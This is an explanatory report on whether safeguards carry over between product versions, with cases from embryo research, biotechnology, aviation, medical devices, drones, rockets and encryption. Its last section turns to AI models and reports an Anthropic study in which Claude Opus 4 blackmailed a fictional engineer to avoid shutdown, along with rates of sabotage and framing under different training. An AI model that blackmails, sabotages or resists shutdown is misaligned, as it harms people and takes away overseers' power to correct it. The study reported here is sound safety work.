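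Famous examples are also a selected sample, because people write histories of safeguards that survived, while those that failed within a year or two leave few traces. The famous examples can show how a safeguard survives, but they are almost no guide to how often this happens. If only three in a hundred early safeguards lasted for decades, someone looking for success stories would still find those three, and they would look just as impressive as if ninety had lasted. The evidence that organisations keep their founding habits has the same weakness.

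It can also be hard to tell a safeguard that prevented a disaster from one that guarded against a disaster that was never likely.

### The 14-day limit on embryo research

In 1979, a year after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation, an ethics board advising the US government proposed that researchers should not keep human embryos alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. A British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed the same limit in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990. Researchers must stop 14 days after fertilisation or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. The streak is a band of cells that marks the future head-to-tail line of the body.

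Warnock wanted a limit that anyone could check. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her explanation that "everyone can count up to 14" and that everyone can keep and examine records. Experts would have had to interpret a rule against growing embryos until they became "too developed", and they would have disagreed.

The 14-day limit on embryo research is the closest historical match to an AI safeguard written before the capability exists. When the limit became law, nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than a few days. In 2016, a British team and an American team each reported growing human embryos for up to 13 days. Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes a collection of views on legal limit* describes these two publications as the first to raise the possibility of exceeding the limit. Both teams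 stopped before reaching it. No federal law required the Americans to stop, but they followed their profession's guidelines.

Five years later, in May 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed growing embryos past 14 days from the list of prohibited work in its guidelines, which many laboratories and journals follow. It did not set a new limit, but called for public discussion, and for specialist review of each proposal in countries where the law allowed such work.

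British law still limits embryo research to the first 14 days of development. In 2024, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses embryo research in the UK, recommended extending the limit to 28 days. It said that researchers could increasingly sustain embryos beyond 14 days and that this could provide valuable information. In a separate account of the decision, HFEA acknowledged that some people object to all embryo research, while others accept the present limit but want scientists to learn more about the first 14 days before anyone extends it.

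The government had not acted on this advice by the summer of 2026. In papers for a July meeting, HFEA (2026) recorded that its chief executive had picked out two bills of interest from the government's new legislative programme, one on patient records and one meant to help regulators in general.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics then recommended a 30-day limit. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* covered the council's report on 8 December 2026. Norah Fogarty of King's College London praised the council for consulting the public, including through a citizens' summit of 110 people. She thinks the question is an ethical one for society to settle, and that a 30-day limit would let researchers see the stages at which some miscarriages and congenital conditions begin.

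Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, was more sceptical. She pointed out that members of the public had heard about the benefits from scientists, who stand to gain most from an extension and whose earlier promises about embryonic stem cells now look exaggerated. She also doubted that the 14-day limit had ever restrained research much, since scientists could not reach it at first and started asking for an extension once it came within reach.

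Her second point affects how strong this case is as evidence. The limit has been law for 36 years, but it barely restricted researchers for the first 26. Only the decade since 2016 has tested it. The professional guideline lasted five years of that decade, while the statute has lasted all ten. The guideline belonged to a society of the scientists it restrained, who could revise it themselves. In Britain, growing an embryo past the limit is a criminal offence, every project needs a licence, and only Parliament can change the rule.

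If the limit was meant to rule out such research permanently, it looks likely to fail soon after it first became inconvenient. But if it was meant to stop scientists from settling the matter alone, it has worked well. British laboratories came within a day or so of the limit in 2016, and since then the regulator, an ethics council and members of the public have all considered the question while the research was on hold. People probably found it easier to agree on a limit in 1990, when no laboratory had to give up an experiment, than they would have in 2016.

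AI developers could set an equally clear limit, but they would find it harder to allow ten years for discussion. A ten-year delay in embryo research postpones knowledge that scientists can still acquire later, and few laboratories can do the work. At the current pace, dozens of AI models would be released and replaced in that time.

The limit is also beginning to fit the science less well. Researchers can now build embryo-like structures from stem cells, without fertilisation. Some of these models skip the earliest stages, so their age in days is a poor guide to how developed they are. Parliament extended the Act in 2008 to cover embryos that mix human and animal material, but the HFEA treats the stem-cell models as a separate and less familiar problem. The European threshold for AI training has a similar weakness.

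### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into a living cell. This recombinant DNA could, for example, allow bacteria to make human insulin. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for the US Congress, reports that scientists at a 1973 conference worried that someone might accidentally turn a harmless microbe into a highly infectious one. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences then asked researchers to postpone certain experiments, asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to draw up guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

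About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and recommended that work proceed under precautions that matched its estimated risk. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and restricted laboratories, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

Donald Fredrickson, then the director of NIH, released the guidelines before his staff had finished the study of environmental effects that federal law called for. He thought he had little choice. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he recalled that the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar, then only about 16 months old, were "losing their hold on the scientists", and that local opponents were threatening to regulate or ban the work themselves.

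The first guidelines suited the science badly, and Fredrickson wrote that within six months they clearly needed revision. The molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who could have told them how unlikely *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory bacterium, was to start an epidemic. NIH had also not included a procedure for amending the guidelines. They hardly changed for two and a half years, because opponents of the research could attack every proposed change on procedural grounds.

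The version of the NIH guidelines that took effect in January 1979 included a procedure for amending them, and even allowed for them to be dropped once nobody needed them. Johnson describes the rapid series of changes that followed, and NIH has kept changing the guidelines since.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| January 1979 | Many experiments become exempt, and containment falls for others | Looser |
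| January 1980 | Containment falls for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the host in about 80 per cent of studies | Looser |
| July 1981 | Research with K-12 becomes exempt | Looser |
| April 1982 | NIH revises the guidelines again but keeps them compulsory for institutions it funds | Mixed |
| 2019 | NIH's national committee stops reviewing individual gene-therapy trials | Looser |
| September 2024 | New requirements begin for research on gene drives | Stricter |
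| August 2026 (draft) | A new policy would cover natural pathogens and toxins, with quicker review of low-risk work | Mixed |

In 1981, when the guidelines were in their sixth year, the biologists Allan Campbell and David Baltimore proposed turning them into a voluntary code with no penalties. The advisory committee considered several versions of this idea before voting 17 to 3 for an alternative that kept the guidelines compulsory.

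Later changes loosened some rules and tightened others. NIH stopped reviewing individual gene-therapy trials, partly because researchers had to report the same information to both NIH and the Food and Drug Administration, which was not required for other kinds of trial. NIH (2024) added a rule that few people could have written in 1976, setting minimum containment and extra duties for local committees for work with gene drives, which are genetic elements that spread through a population faster than ordinary inheritance would allow.

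NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace the guidelines after nearly 50 years. Three parts of the old system would survive. Each institution would still need a biosafety committee with at least two outside members. Laboratories would still work at one of four containment levels. Institutions would still have to comply as a condition of their funding. NIH's comparison (2026) shows that committees could let one member approve some low-risk experiments, which the present rules forbid, and that institutions would have to post all their incident reports online. The new rules would also no longer cover genetically modified plants.

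Funding did the most to keep the system in place. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* notes that NIH was the main funder of this research and had the scientific authority to set standards. Congress considered a dozen bills on the subject in 1977 and 1978 but passed none. A funding condition was easier to revise than a statute, and it reached nearly every university laboratory. It did not bind private companies, although Johnson says most chose to comply. Scientists at NIH-funded universities risked losing a grant if they broke the rules, a penalty that voluntary promises about AI lack.

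The evidence that the guidelines prevented harm is much weaker than the evidence that they lasted. No epidemic has come from recombinant DNA, but within ten years many scientists had concluded that the original fears were exaggerated. The strict early rules for E. coli K-12 probably protected nobody. They slowed research for a few years, and their main benefit may have been reassuring the public enough for the research to continue.

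Critics have also complained that the organisers of Asilomar did not discuss biological weapons. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* explains that people thought an international convention against such weapons had largely dealt with the problem. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* calls the threat one of the most significant but under-studied aspects of the meeting. In June 1982 the NIH committee again declined to ban the use of recombinant DNA for weapons, because it considered the convention broad enough.

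The Soviet Union had signed the convention but was secretly running a huge weapons programme that included genetically engineering disease-causing microbes. A clause in an American funding condition would not have stopped it. But the omission lasted along with the rest of the system, and in 2026 NIH was still asking for advice on "any biosecurity challenges". When a safeguard lasts, its gaps can last too, because people assume that somebody has already dealt with the subject.

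The other complaint was that scientists had gathered to judge the safety of their own research without the public. GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified crops, recalls that the organisers eventually let in some journalists. NIH partly corrected this when Fredrickson held a public hearing in February 1976, which many scientists resented, and when 14 new members, six of them non-biologists, joined the advisory committee in December 1978.

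Hurlbut (2025) writes in *Taking responsibility* that Asilomar's legacy is its approach to scientific self-regulation, not its specific rules. That fairly describes how people remember the meeting. In Fredrickson's account, though, self-regulation worked for little more than a year before it needed a government agency with funding.

### Jet airliners

Aircraft have the best data of the three cases. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides Western-built jets into four generations and gives each generation's fatal accident rate, averaged over ten years. "Fatal" here includes accidents with serious injuries but no deaths. The rates for the first two generations are the last available before those aircraft became rare.

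| Generation | In service from | Main change | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early jets with dials and gauges | 2.45 | Early 1980s |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 | Late 2000s |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays and navigation computers | 0.14 | 2025 |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire controls | 0.04 | 2025 |

Airbus groups aircraft by technology more than age, and puts the Boeing 737 MAX of 2017 in generation 3. The figures leave out the Boeing 787 that crashed in June 2025, killing 260 people, because investigators have not yet established the cause. Including it would raise the generation 4 rate by less than 0.01, since generation 4 aircraft have made well over 100 million flights in the past ten years. Airbus has a commercial interest in the comparison, as its aircraft made 79 per cent of generation 4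 flights in 2025.

Better aircraft explain only part of the improvement. The first and last rows are more than forty years apart, and crew training and air traffic control also improved in that time, while regulation became stricter. Generations 3 and 4 are easier to compare because both flew in the same decade under much the same rules. Generation 3 still had more than three times as many fatal accidents per flight, though part of that gap may come from differences in airlines, routes and maintenance.

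Airbus's figures also allow an estimate of how much newer aircraft contributed to the fall in the accident rate. In 2005 generation 2 aircraft made 10 per cent of flights, generation 3 made 68 per cent and generation 4 made 22 per cent. By 2025 generation 3 made 41 per cent and generation 4 made 59 per cent. If each generation had kept the rate in the table, the switch to newer aircraft would have cut the overall rate from about 0.2 to 0.08. The actual rate fell further, from 0.39 to 0.09. By this estimate, newer aircraft account for a little under half of the fall, and the rest came from each generation becoming safer to fly. The estimate is rough because the 2005 rate represents about nine accidents and the 2025 rate only three.

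Terrain warnings made existing aircraft safer. In December 1974 a TWA Boeing 727 flew into a mountain ridge while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same ridge about six weeks earlier after the same misunderstanding with air traffic control. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

Two lasting safeguards came out of the crash. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to fit large jets with a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. In 1976, NASA began to run a confidential system through which pilots and controllers could report dangerous mistakes. NASA has no power to punish anyone, and the FAA agreed to waive penalties for most unintentional violations that people reported promptly. All airlines could then learn from a near miss at one of them.

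The first terrain warning device measured only the distance to the ground directly below, so it gave little warning of a steep mountain ahead. After an American Airlines jet hit a mountain in Colombia in 1995, the FAA required an improved version that compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain. Airlines had to install it in new aircraft and, by 2005, in existing ones. The safeguard lasted because regulators continued to require a warning device but updated the type that airlines had to use.

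Airbus' *Accident Rates* reports that fatal crashes in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground were 87 per cent less frequent for generation 3 aircraft than for generation 2. It credits better displays and navigation as well as the warnings. For generation 4, it reports a 91 per cent drop in fatal accidents caused by loss of control, compared with generation 3. Fly-by-wire aircraft pass the pilot's commands through a computer, which can block any that would stall or overstress the aircraft. Because this safeguard is the new technology itself, it makes little sense to ask which of the two saved lives.

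Safeguards that were optional for airlines have spread more slowly. In 2013, according to Aerossurance's *Airbus Report*, the rate at which aircraft ran off runways had barely changed despite progress on other kinds of accident. Technology to reduce such accidents has been available for more than 18 years. Airbus sells a system that warns pilots when they are likely to run out of runway, but only 18 per cent of the world's fleet had it in 2025.

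Aviation's safeguards last from one aircraft to the next for several reasons. A regulator must certify each new type before it can carry passengers, and can order changes to aircraft already in service. Permanent bodies investigate accidents, and under international rules their purpose is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. Manufacturers and airlines also have reason to cooperate, because crashes are public, expensive and bad for ticket sales.

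Aviation also had time to learn from its accidents. The four generations began 12, 16 and 8 years apart, and a single aircraft often flies for more than 20 years, so a lesson that took investigators two years to learn still applied to nearly the whole fleet. A two-year investigation of an AI model would often end after its maker had withdrawn the model, and the findings would help only if the next model had the same fault. Even in aviation, AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* describes the airline industry association's concern that slow accident investigations are holding back further safety improvements.

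## Safeguards that were lost or became outdated between versions

A new version can also lose a safeguard, or keep one that no longer works. The well-known failures are no more representative than the successes, because investigators mostly write long reports about disasters. But those reports explain in detail how each safeguard failed.

### A radiation machine without its interlocks

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, began selling the Therac-25 radiation machine in late 1982. Clinics in the United States and Canada installed eleven. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, letters and government files.

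The machine treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons. For deeper ones, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each kind of treatment. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive a huge dose.

On the earlier Therac-20, independent circuits monitored the beam, and mechanical interlocks stopped the machine from running in an unsafe state. Its engineers had added a computer to an older machine that already worked without one, so the software was only a convenience. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and chose to rely on software instead of duplicating all the hardware protections. Some of that software came from the Therac-20 and the older Therac-6.

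In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She corrected the letter and started the treatment. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made within that time. One part of the program positioned the turntable for electrons while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. Later simulations suggested that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, instead of the 180 his doctors had prescribed. He died five months later. In April, a second patient at the hospital received an overdose in the same way and died within three weeks.

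The Therac-20 had the same software error. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that his machine blew fuses, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students began using it. After the Tyler accidents, he worked out that the students were triggering the bug by editing prescriptions in unusual ways. The machine's protective circuits had stopped the beam from turning on, so the error had never hurt anyone, and nobody had looked for it.

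Years of safe treatment had tested the software and the interlocks together. AECL kept the software but dropped many of the protections that had made its faults harmless.

A proper safety analysis might have caught the problem, but the one AECL carried out in March 1983 left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, and Leveson and Turner found no justification for the number.

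AECL also kept looking for a single faulty part. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, it blamed a small switch, modified it and told customers that the machine was now at least five orders of magnitude safer. Four more overdoses followed. The last, at Yakima in Washington State, involved a different software error from the one at Tyler. A clinic in Vancouver had meanwhile added its own hardware interlock, which AECL described as redundant. AECL recalled the machines in 1987 and added hardware protection against software errors.

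Engineers drew different lessons from the Therac-25 accidents. Leveson's *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written three decades later, observes that where designers still use hardware backups, software often controls those too.

### Drone fences that became warnings

AECL did not realise how much safety had depended on the interlocks, but DJI, the Chinese company that leads the market for small drones, knew exactly what protection it was removing.

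DJI introduced geofencing in 2013. Its drones compared their position with a stored map and would not enter restricted areas, such as those around airports and prisons. On 13 January 2025, DJI replaced these no-fly zones in the United States with warnings. PetaPixel's *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely* (2025) explains that a pilot can dismiss the warning and continue flying.

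DJI (2025) described its geofences as a voluntary feature from a time when drones had few formal rules. Regulators had since published their own maps of restricted airspace, made operators responsible for obeying them, and introduced Remote ID, which requires drones to broadcast their identity.

DJI had practical reasons too. Its safeguard from 2013 had come to conflict with the official system that regulators built later. In a follow-up, DJI pointed out that a pilot could get instant approval from the FAA to fly near an airport, but then had to apply to DJI and wait for an employee to unlock the drone. The delay was a particular problem for emergency services. DJI had also based its airport zones on an international standard that did not always match the FAA's map, so some pilots could not tell which was right.

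Some people suspected another motive. Moore's *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* noted that the announcement came ten days after the US Commerce Department took a step towards banning DJI's drones. DJI denied any connection. It had already made the same change in Britain and several European Union countries in January 2024, which supports its account.

The FAA could not easily have stopped DJI. The agency told reporters in 2025 that it did not require manufacturers to use geofencing. Some years earlier, it had said it had no legal authority over the maps, according to Bloomberg Government's *Gatwick-Style Drone Chaos Could Happen Here, Absent FAA Clarity*.

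After close calls near John F. Kennedy Airport in 2015, Senator Chuck Schumer introduced a bill to make geofencing compulsory. Fortune (2015) quoted a lawyer, Kevin Pomfret, who saw DJI's latest geofencing feature as an example of the industry addressing officials' concerns in the hope of avoiding harsher laws. Regulators never imposed a requirement. If Pomfret was right, DJI's voluntary geofencing helped to prevent a legal requirement, which left the company free to withdraw the feature ten years later.

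It is still unclear how much protection the public lost. Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories* reports that Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, warned of an "enormous impact", especially among pilots who know little about airspace rules. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study for the FAA, predicted more flights into protected areas. Its researchers had detected a suspicious flight over a federal prison in Indiana before the change, so the geofences had not kept every drone out.

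More worryingly, an earlier study by Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University found that geofencing did little to deter unauthorised flights unless it strictly restricted them, according to AVweb's *ERAU Study Finds Drone Collision Risks Near Airports*. DJI removed the strict restrictions and kept the warnings.

The FAA's sighting reports are not enough to answer the question. *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026) gives 617 sightings near airports from April to June 2025 and 601 in the same months of 2026. Both figures are from after the change, so they show only that the number has not kept rising. Some sightings are probably also mistakes. In June 2026, a JetBlue pilot reported hitting a drone near New York, but inspectors found no damage to the aircraft.

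In May 2026, the FAA proposed a partial replacement. sUAS News' *No-Fly Zones for Drones* (2026) explains that prisons, chemical plants and similar sites could apply for restrictions above their own land, for up to five years at a time. Each site would need equipment to receive Remote ID signals. A prison could then detect a drone overhead and help the police trace its owner, but this would not stop the drone from arriving. ASSURE found that many flights are too short to leave much opportunity to intervene.

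### A rocket that flew outside its software's limits

The uncrewed European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, less than 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the loss to software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 used nearly the same guidance unit, a device that measures the rocket's movements and angle. Part of its software aligned the sensors before launch. On Ariane 4, this part kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that, if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, engineers could restart the countdown without repeating an alignment that took at least 45 minutes. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it "for commonality reasons". Lions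 and his colleagues presumed that the engineers had not wanted to change software that worked.

The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that could hold only a limited range of values. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number went out of range and the guidance unit shut down.

Years earlier, engineers had identified seven variables that might cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent, and because they believed each either could not reach the limit or had a wide margin. This was true of horizontal speed on Ariane 4, whose flight path kept the value within range, but nobody checked it against Ariane 5's flight path. The project's partners had agreed to leave the new flight path out of the guidance unit's specification.

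The rocket carried a second guidance unit in case the first failed. This protects well against random hardware faults, which rarely affect two units at once. But both units ran the same software, so the backup shut down for the same reason as the main one, a twentieth of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic message as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke apart.

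Lions and his colleagues concluded that a unit in this position should keep sending its best estimate instead of shutting down. The engineers had assumed software was correct until somebody showed otherwise, so they had planned only for equipment failures.

A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have revealed the fault. The engineers had planned to test the real guidance units in full flight simulations, but in 1992 they decided to use software stand-ins instead. The board accepted that they had valid technical reasons but thought they had taken a definite risk by assuming that use on Ariane 4 had proved the unit fit for Ariane 5.

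In the worked example, a safeguard became slightly less suitable with each version. By contrast, the decision to leave horizontal speed unprotected was sound on every Ariane 4 flight and failed completely on the first Ariane 5 flight, so a long record of success would not have revealed the problem.

### A flight control that grew after its safety assessment

The Boeing 737 MAX's design changed during development, but parts of its safety assessment still described the earlier design.

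The 737 was designed in the 1960s to sit close to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger engines higher and further forward. This made the nose rise too readily in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail.

In the first design, MCAS could move the tail by no more than 0.6 degrees. It acted only when the wing's angle to the airflow and the g-force were both high, which would happen only in an extreme turn at high speed. In 2016, test flights showed that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to cover this, let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, and dropped the g-force condition. A false reading from a single airflow-angle sensor could then trigger it.

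*The Seattle Times* reported in March 2019 that the safety analysis Boeing had given the FAA still contained the 0.6-degree limit and did not account for MCAS activating repeatedly. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA's test pilots knew about the expansion of MCAS, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they did not. An FAA spokesman told *The New York Times* that the change had not required a new safety assessment because it did not affect flight at high cruising speeds, which the agency considered the most critical phase.

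Boeing had tested in a simulator how pilots would react if MCAS moved the tail when it should not. The US National Transportation Safety Board later pointed out that these tests had not included a faulty sensor, which would have set off several other alarms at the same time. Pilots faced both the faulty sensor and the alarms on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

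Boeing had used a similar function on a military tanker, the KC-46. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) write in *Unsafe at any AUC* that Boeing presented the function's success on the tanker to regulators as sufficient evidence for the MAX. But the tanker's system compared two sensors and gave priority to the pilots' commands. Its good record, like that of the Therac-20's software, came partly from protections that the new version lacked.

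Some of the failure was due to dishonesty more than poor paperwork. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training MAX pilots would need. A jury later acquitted one of the two of fraud.

Critics also blamed grandfathering, which means approving a new version wholly or partly under the older rules that covered its predecessor. The FAA issued a type certificate, its approval of an aircraft's design, for the first 737 in 1967. Boeing applied to amend that certificate for the MAX instead of seeking a new one, and the FAA approved the amendment in 2017. A changed aircraft generally has to meet current rules, but the manufacturer can use older ones for parts that the change does not affect, or where meeting the current rules would be impractical or add little to safety. The FAA therefore excused the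 MAX from some newer standards for how an aircraft alerts its crew.

Grandfathering probably contributed indirectly to the problems with MCAS, which was new to the 737 and therefore not exempt. Boeing wanted the MAX to be so similar to earlier 737s that pilots could switch without simulator training, so it had a reason to play down a new system. The approval process also focused on each changed part separately. In 2019, an international panel of regulators that reviewed the certification recommended that officials assess how changes affect the whole aircraft.

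Regulators have good reasons to allow some grandfathering. Parts that have flown safely for decades are often better understood than new ones. If every improvement required recertifying the whole aircraft, manufacturers would probably make fewer improvements, and airlines would keep older aircraft longer.

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020 with a revised MCAS. The system now compares readings from two sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and never pushes the nose down harder than pilots can counter by pulling back on the controls. The next month, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that manoeuvre the aircraft without a command from the pilot.

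To limit grandfathering, the same law barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after a two-year deadline. Two more MAX models were still awaiting approval when the deadline arrived, and applying the rule would have set them apart from the rest of the family. Congress exempted them in December 2022, on condition that Boeing add two safety features across the MAX fleet, one of them a further check on the angle of the airflow.

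### Medical devices with a long ancestry

An amended aircraft certificate at least refers to one family of aircraft from one manufacturer, but American regulators can approve a medical device based on the approval of a competitor's product, which may itself have been approved based on another product.

Leveson and Turner explain that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required only a "pre-market notification" for the Therac-25. The maker had to show that the machine was substantially equivalent, in safety and effectiveness, to a product already on sale. This route, called 510(k) after a section of the law, dates from 1976, when Congress first gave the FDA broad powers over medical devices. Manufacturers use it for most devices that need the agency's permission. They can compare a new device to one that was itself allowed on the market by equivalence, so chains of comparison build up over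 decades.

In 2013, Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the chain of earlier devices behind the ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball that turned in a metal cup, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Its maker, DePuy, did not have to test it in a clinical trial before selling it in the United States. The chain went back more than five decades and included 95 different devices. Surgeons had long since stopped using some of the early metal-on-metal hips in it because too many failed.

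DePuy recalled the ASR XL hip implant in 2010, after British records showed that about 13 per cent of patients had needed another operation within five years. Around 93,000 people worldwide had received it or a related device. In many of them, metal particles from the joint had damaged the surrounding tissue.

A chain like this can fail even if every comparison in it is reasonable. If each device shares 95 per cent of what matters for safety with the one before it, then after 20 steps the newest device shares only about 36 per cent with the first. Manufacturers could also cite one earlier device with a similar shape and another made of the same material, even if nobody had tried the two features together in a patient. In 2016, the FDA stopped allowing this route for metal-on-metal total hip replacements and required evidence that each one was safe and effective.

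AI devices go through the same system. In a 2023 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Urs Muehlematter, Christian Bluethgen and Kerstin Vokinger examined the chains of predecessors behind AI devices that the FDA had cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of the devices had an immediate predecessor that did not use AI. Among radiology devices, the AI's task often changed from one device to the next. A program that measures an organ and one that looks for tumours can both count as image-processing software, but they make different mistakes.

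The researchers found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself. This is mildly reassuring, though doctors notice a loose hip implant more easily than a program that misses slightly too many tumours. Even when a new device is judged by its equivalence to an older one, the FDA can ask for performance data, and it often does for AI. It also now lets makers agree some future changes with it in advance.

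Abolishing the equivalence route would often be expensive for little benefit. A company that improves the handle of a surgical instrument, for example, does not need to repeat a clinical trial. But equivalence works badly when the new feature creates the danger, because the older device's record contains no evidence about that feature.

### Weak encryption that outlived the law behind it

In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export so that American intelligence agencies could still read foreign communications. American companies could generally sell web software abroad only if it used short keys, which a well-equipped agency could break. They gave their software a weak "export-grade" mode as well as a strong one, and web servers supported both so that foreign customers could connect.

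The government lifted most of these restrictions in January 2000, but the weak mode stayed in widely used software. It did no obvious harm, since modern browsers did not request it, and removing it risked cutting off customers with old browsers. In 2015, researchers found two ways for an attacker to force modern connections to use it anyway. By then, an attacker could break one of the old 512-bit export keys in a few hours with about $100 of rented computing.

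Many web servers were still exposed 15 years after the rule ended. In March 2015, researchers found that 26 per cent of all web servers that offered encryption, and 37 per cent of those with certificates that browsers trusted, were vulnerable through one export-grade method. In May, another team found that 8.4 per cent of the million most popular websites still supported a second export-grade method. In 2016, researchers reported a related attack that used the export-grade mode of an even older protocol and threatened a third of encrypted web servers.

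The export limits were a safeguard only from the government's point of view, and they failed to serve even the government's purpose because foreign programmers could write strong encryption themselves. The weakness they left behind also exposed American websites, including some government sites. Washington could repeal the law with one decision, but browser makers and the operators of millions of servers then had to remove the old encryption mode, and few of them knew it was still there.

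### Approvals that outlast their conditions

In most of these cases, people passed on an approval, a good record or a name, but not the conditions that had made it valid. The Therac-25 reused software with a record of years of safe use, but left out the interlocks. Ariane 5 used a proven guidance unit on a flight path where nobody had shown it would work. DJI kept the name "geofencing" after the system stopped preventing flights, and insisted that the system had "not been removed".

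The people involved often could not easily see what the conditions were. Lions and his colleagues found no explanation in the guidance unit's source code for leaving three variables unprotected. The reasoning was elsewhere in the project's many documents, where outside reviewers were unlikely to find it. Lions and his colleagues recommended that engineers give such justifications the same attention as the code, and state every restriction on a device's use. Leveson and Turner also advise engineers to record the reasons for design decisions, so that nobody accidentally undoes one in a later version.

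Written conditions would not have been enough on the MAX. Boeing's analysis included the limit of 0.6 degrees, but some officials who relied on it never learned that the number had changed. Somebody also has to compare the new version with the old conditions whenever the design changes, not only when the manufacturer first applies for approval.

When Leveson and Turner wrote, the US Air Force required companies that built space systems for it to give users a report on each system's hazards, its operating limits and any earlier accidents with similar hardware. After approval, the company had to update the report with every change to the system's design or operation that affected safety. Leveson and Turner thought the full programme impractical for commercial products, but suggested that governments could require manufacturers to give their customers similar information. They also thought that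 requiring this of every manufacturer would reduce the competitive pressure to keep such information secret.

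## Whether AI safeguards carry over from one model to the next

AI developers protect people from a model in four main ways. They train it to behave well, run separate software that monitors users' requests and the model's answers, test the model before release, and publish policies on what they will do if a test goes badly. Replacing the model affects each of these differently. For example, a developer can often keep the monitoring software but may have to repeat the training in good behaviour.

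### Behaviour trained into the model

A developer first trains a base model to predict enormous amounts of text. The base model will continue a threat as readily as an apology, so the developer trains it further, with example conversations and rewards, until it acts like a helpful assistant. The results of this further training exist only in that model's parameters. Some new versions are the same base model with more training, and they inherit its behaviour unless the extra training disturbs it. With a new base model, the developer still has the teaching material and knows what worked, but has to do the further training again.

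Safety training data that worked for earlier models can also become inadequate for later ones. In 2025, Anthropic tested models in a fictional company where they learned that a man was about to shut them down and was having an affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96 per cent of the time. In the longer technical account, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced this mostly to a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of the examples for the Claude 4 models were chat conversations, in which the model had no tools and could not act by itself. Such examples had been enough while people mainly used Claude to chat, but they were inadequate for a model that could read a company's emails and send its own, much as Ariane 4's software was inadequate for Ariane 5.

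Kutasov and colleagues then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training. They measured how often it misbehaved in three tests designed to get it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount (tokens, or fragments of words) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar traps, with the model behaving well | 30 million | 15% |
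| Similar traps, with the model also explaining its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

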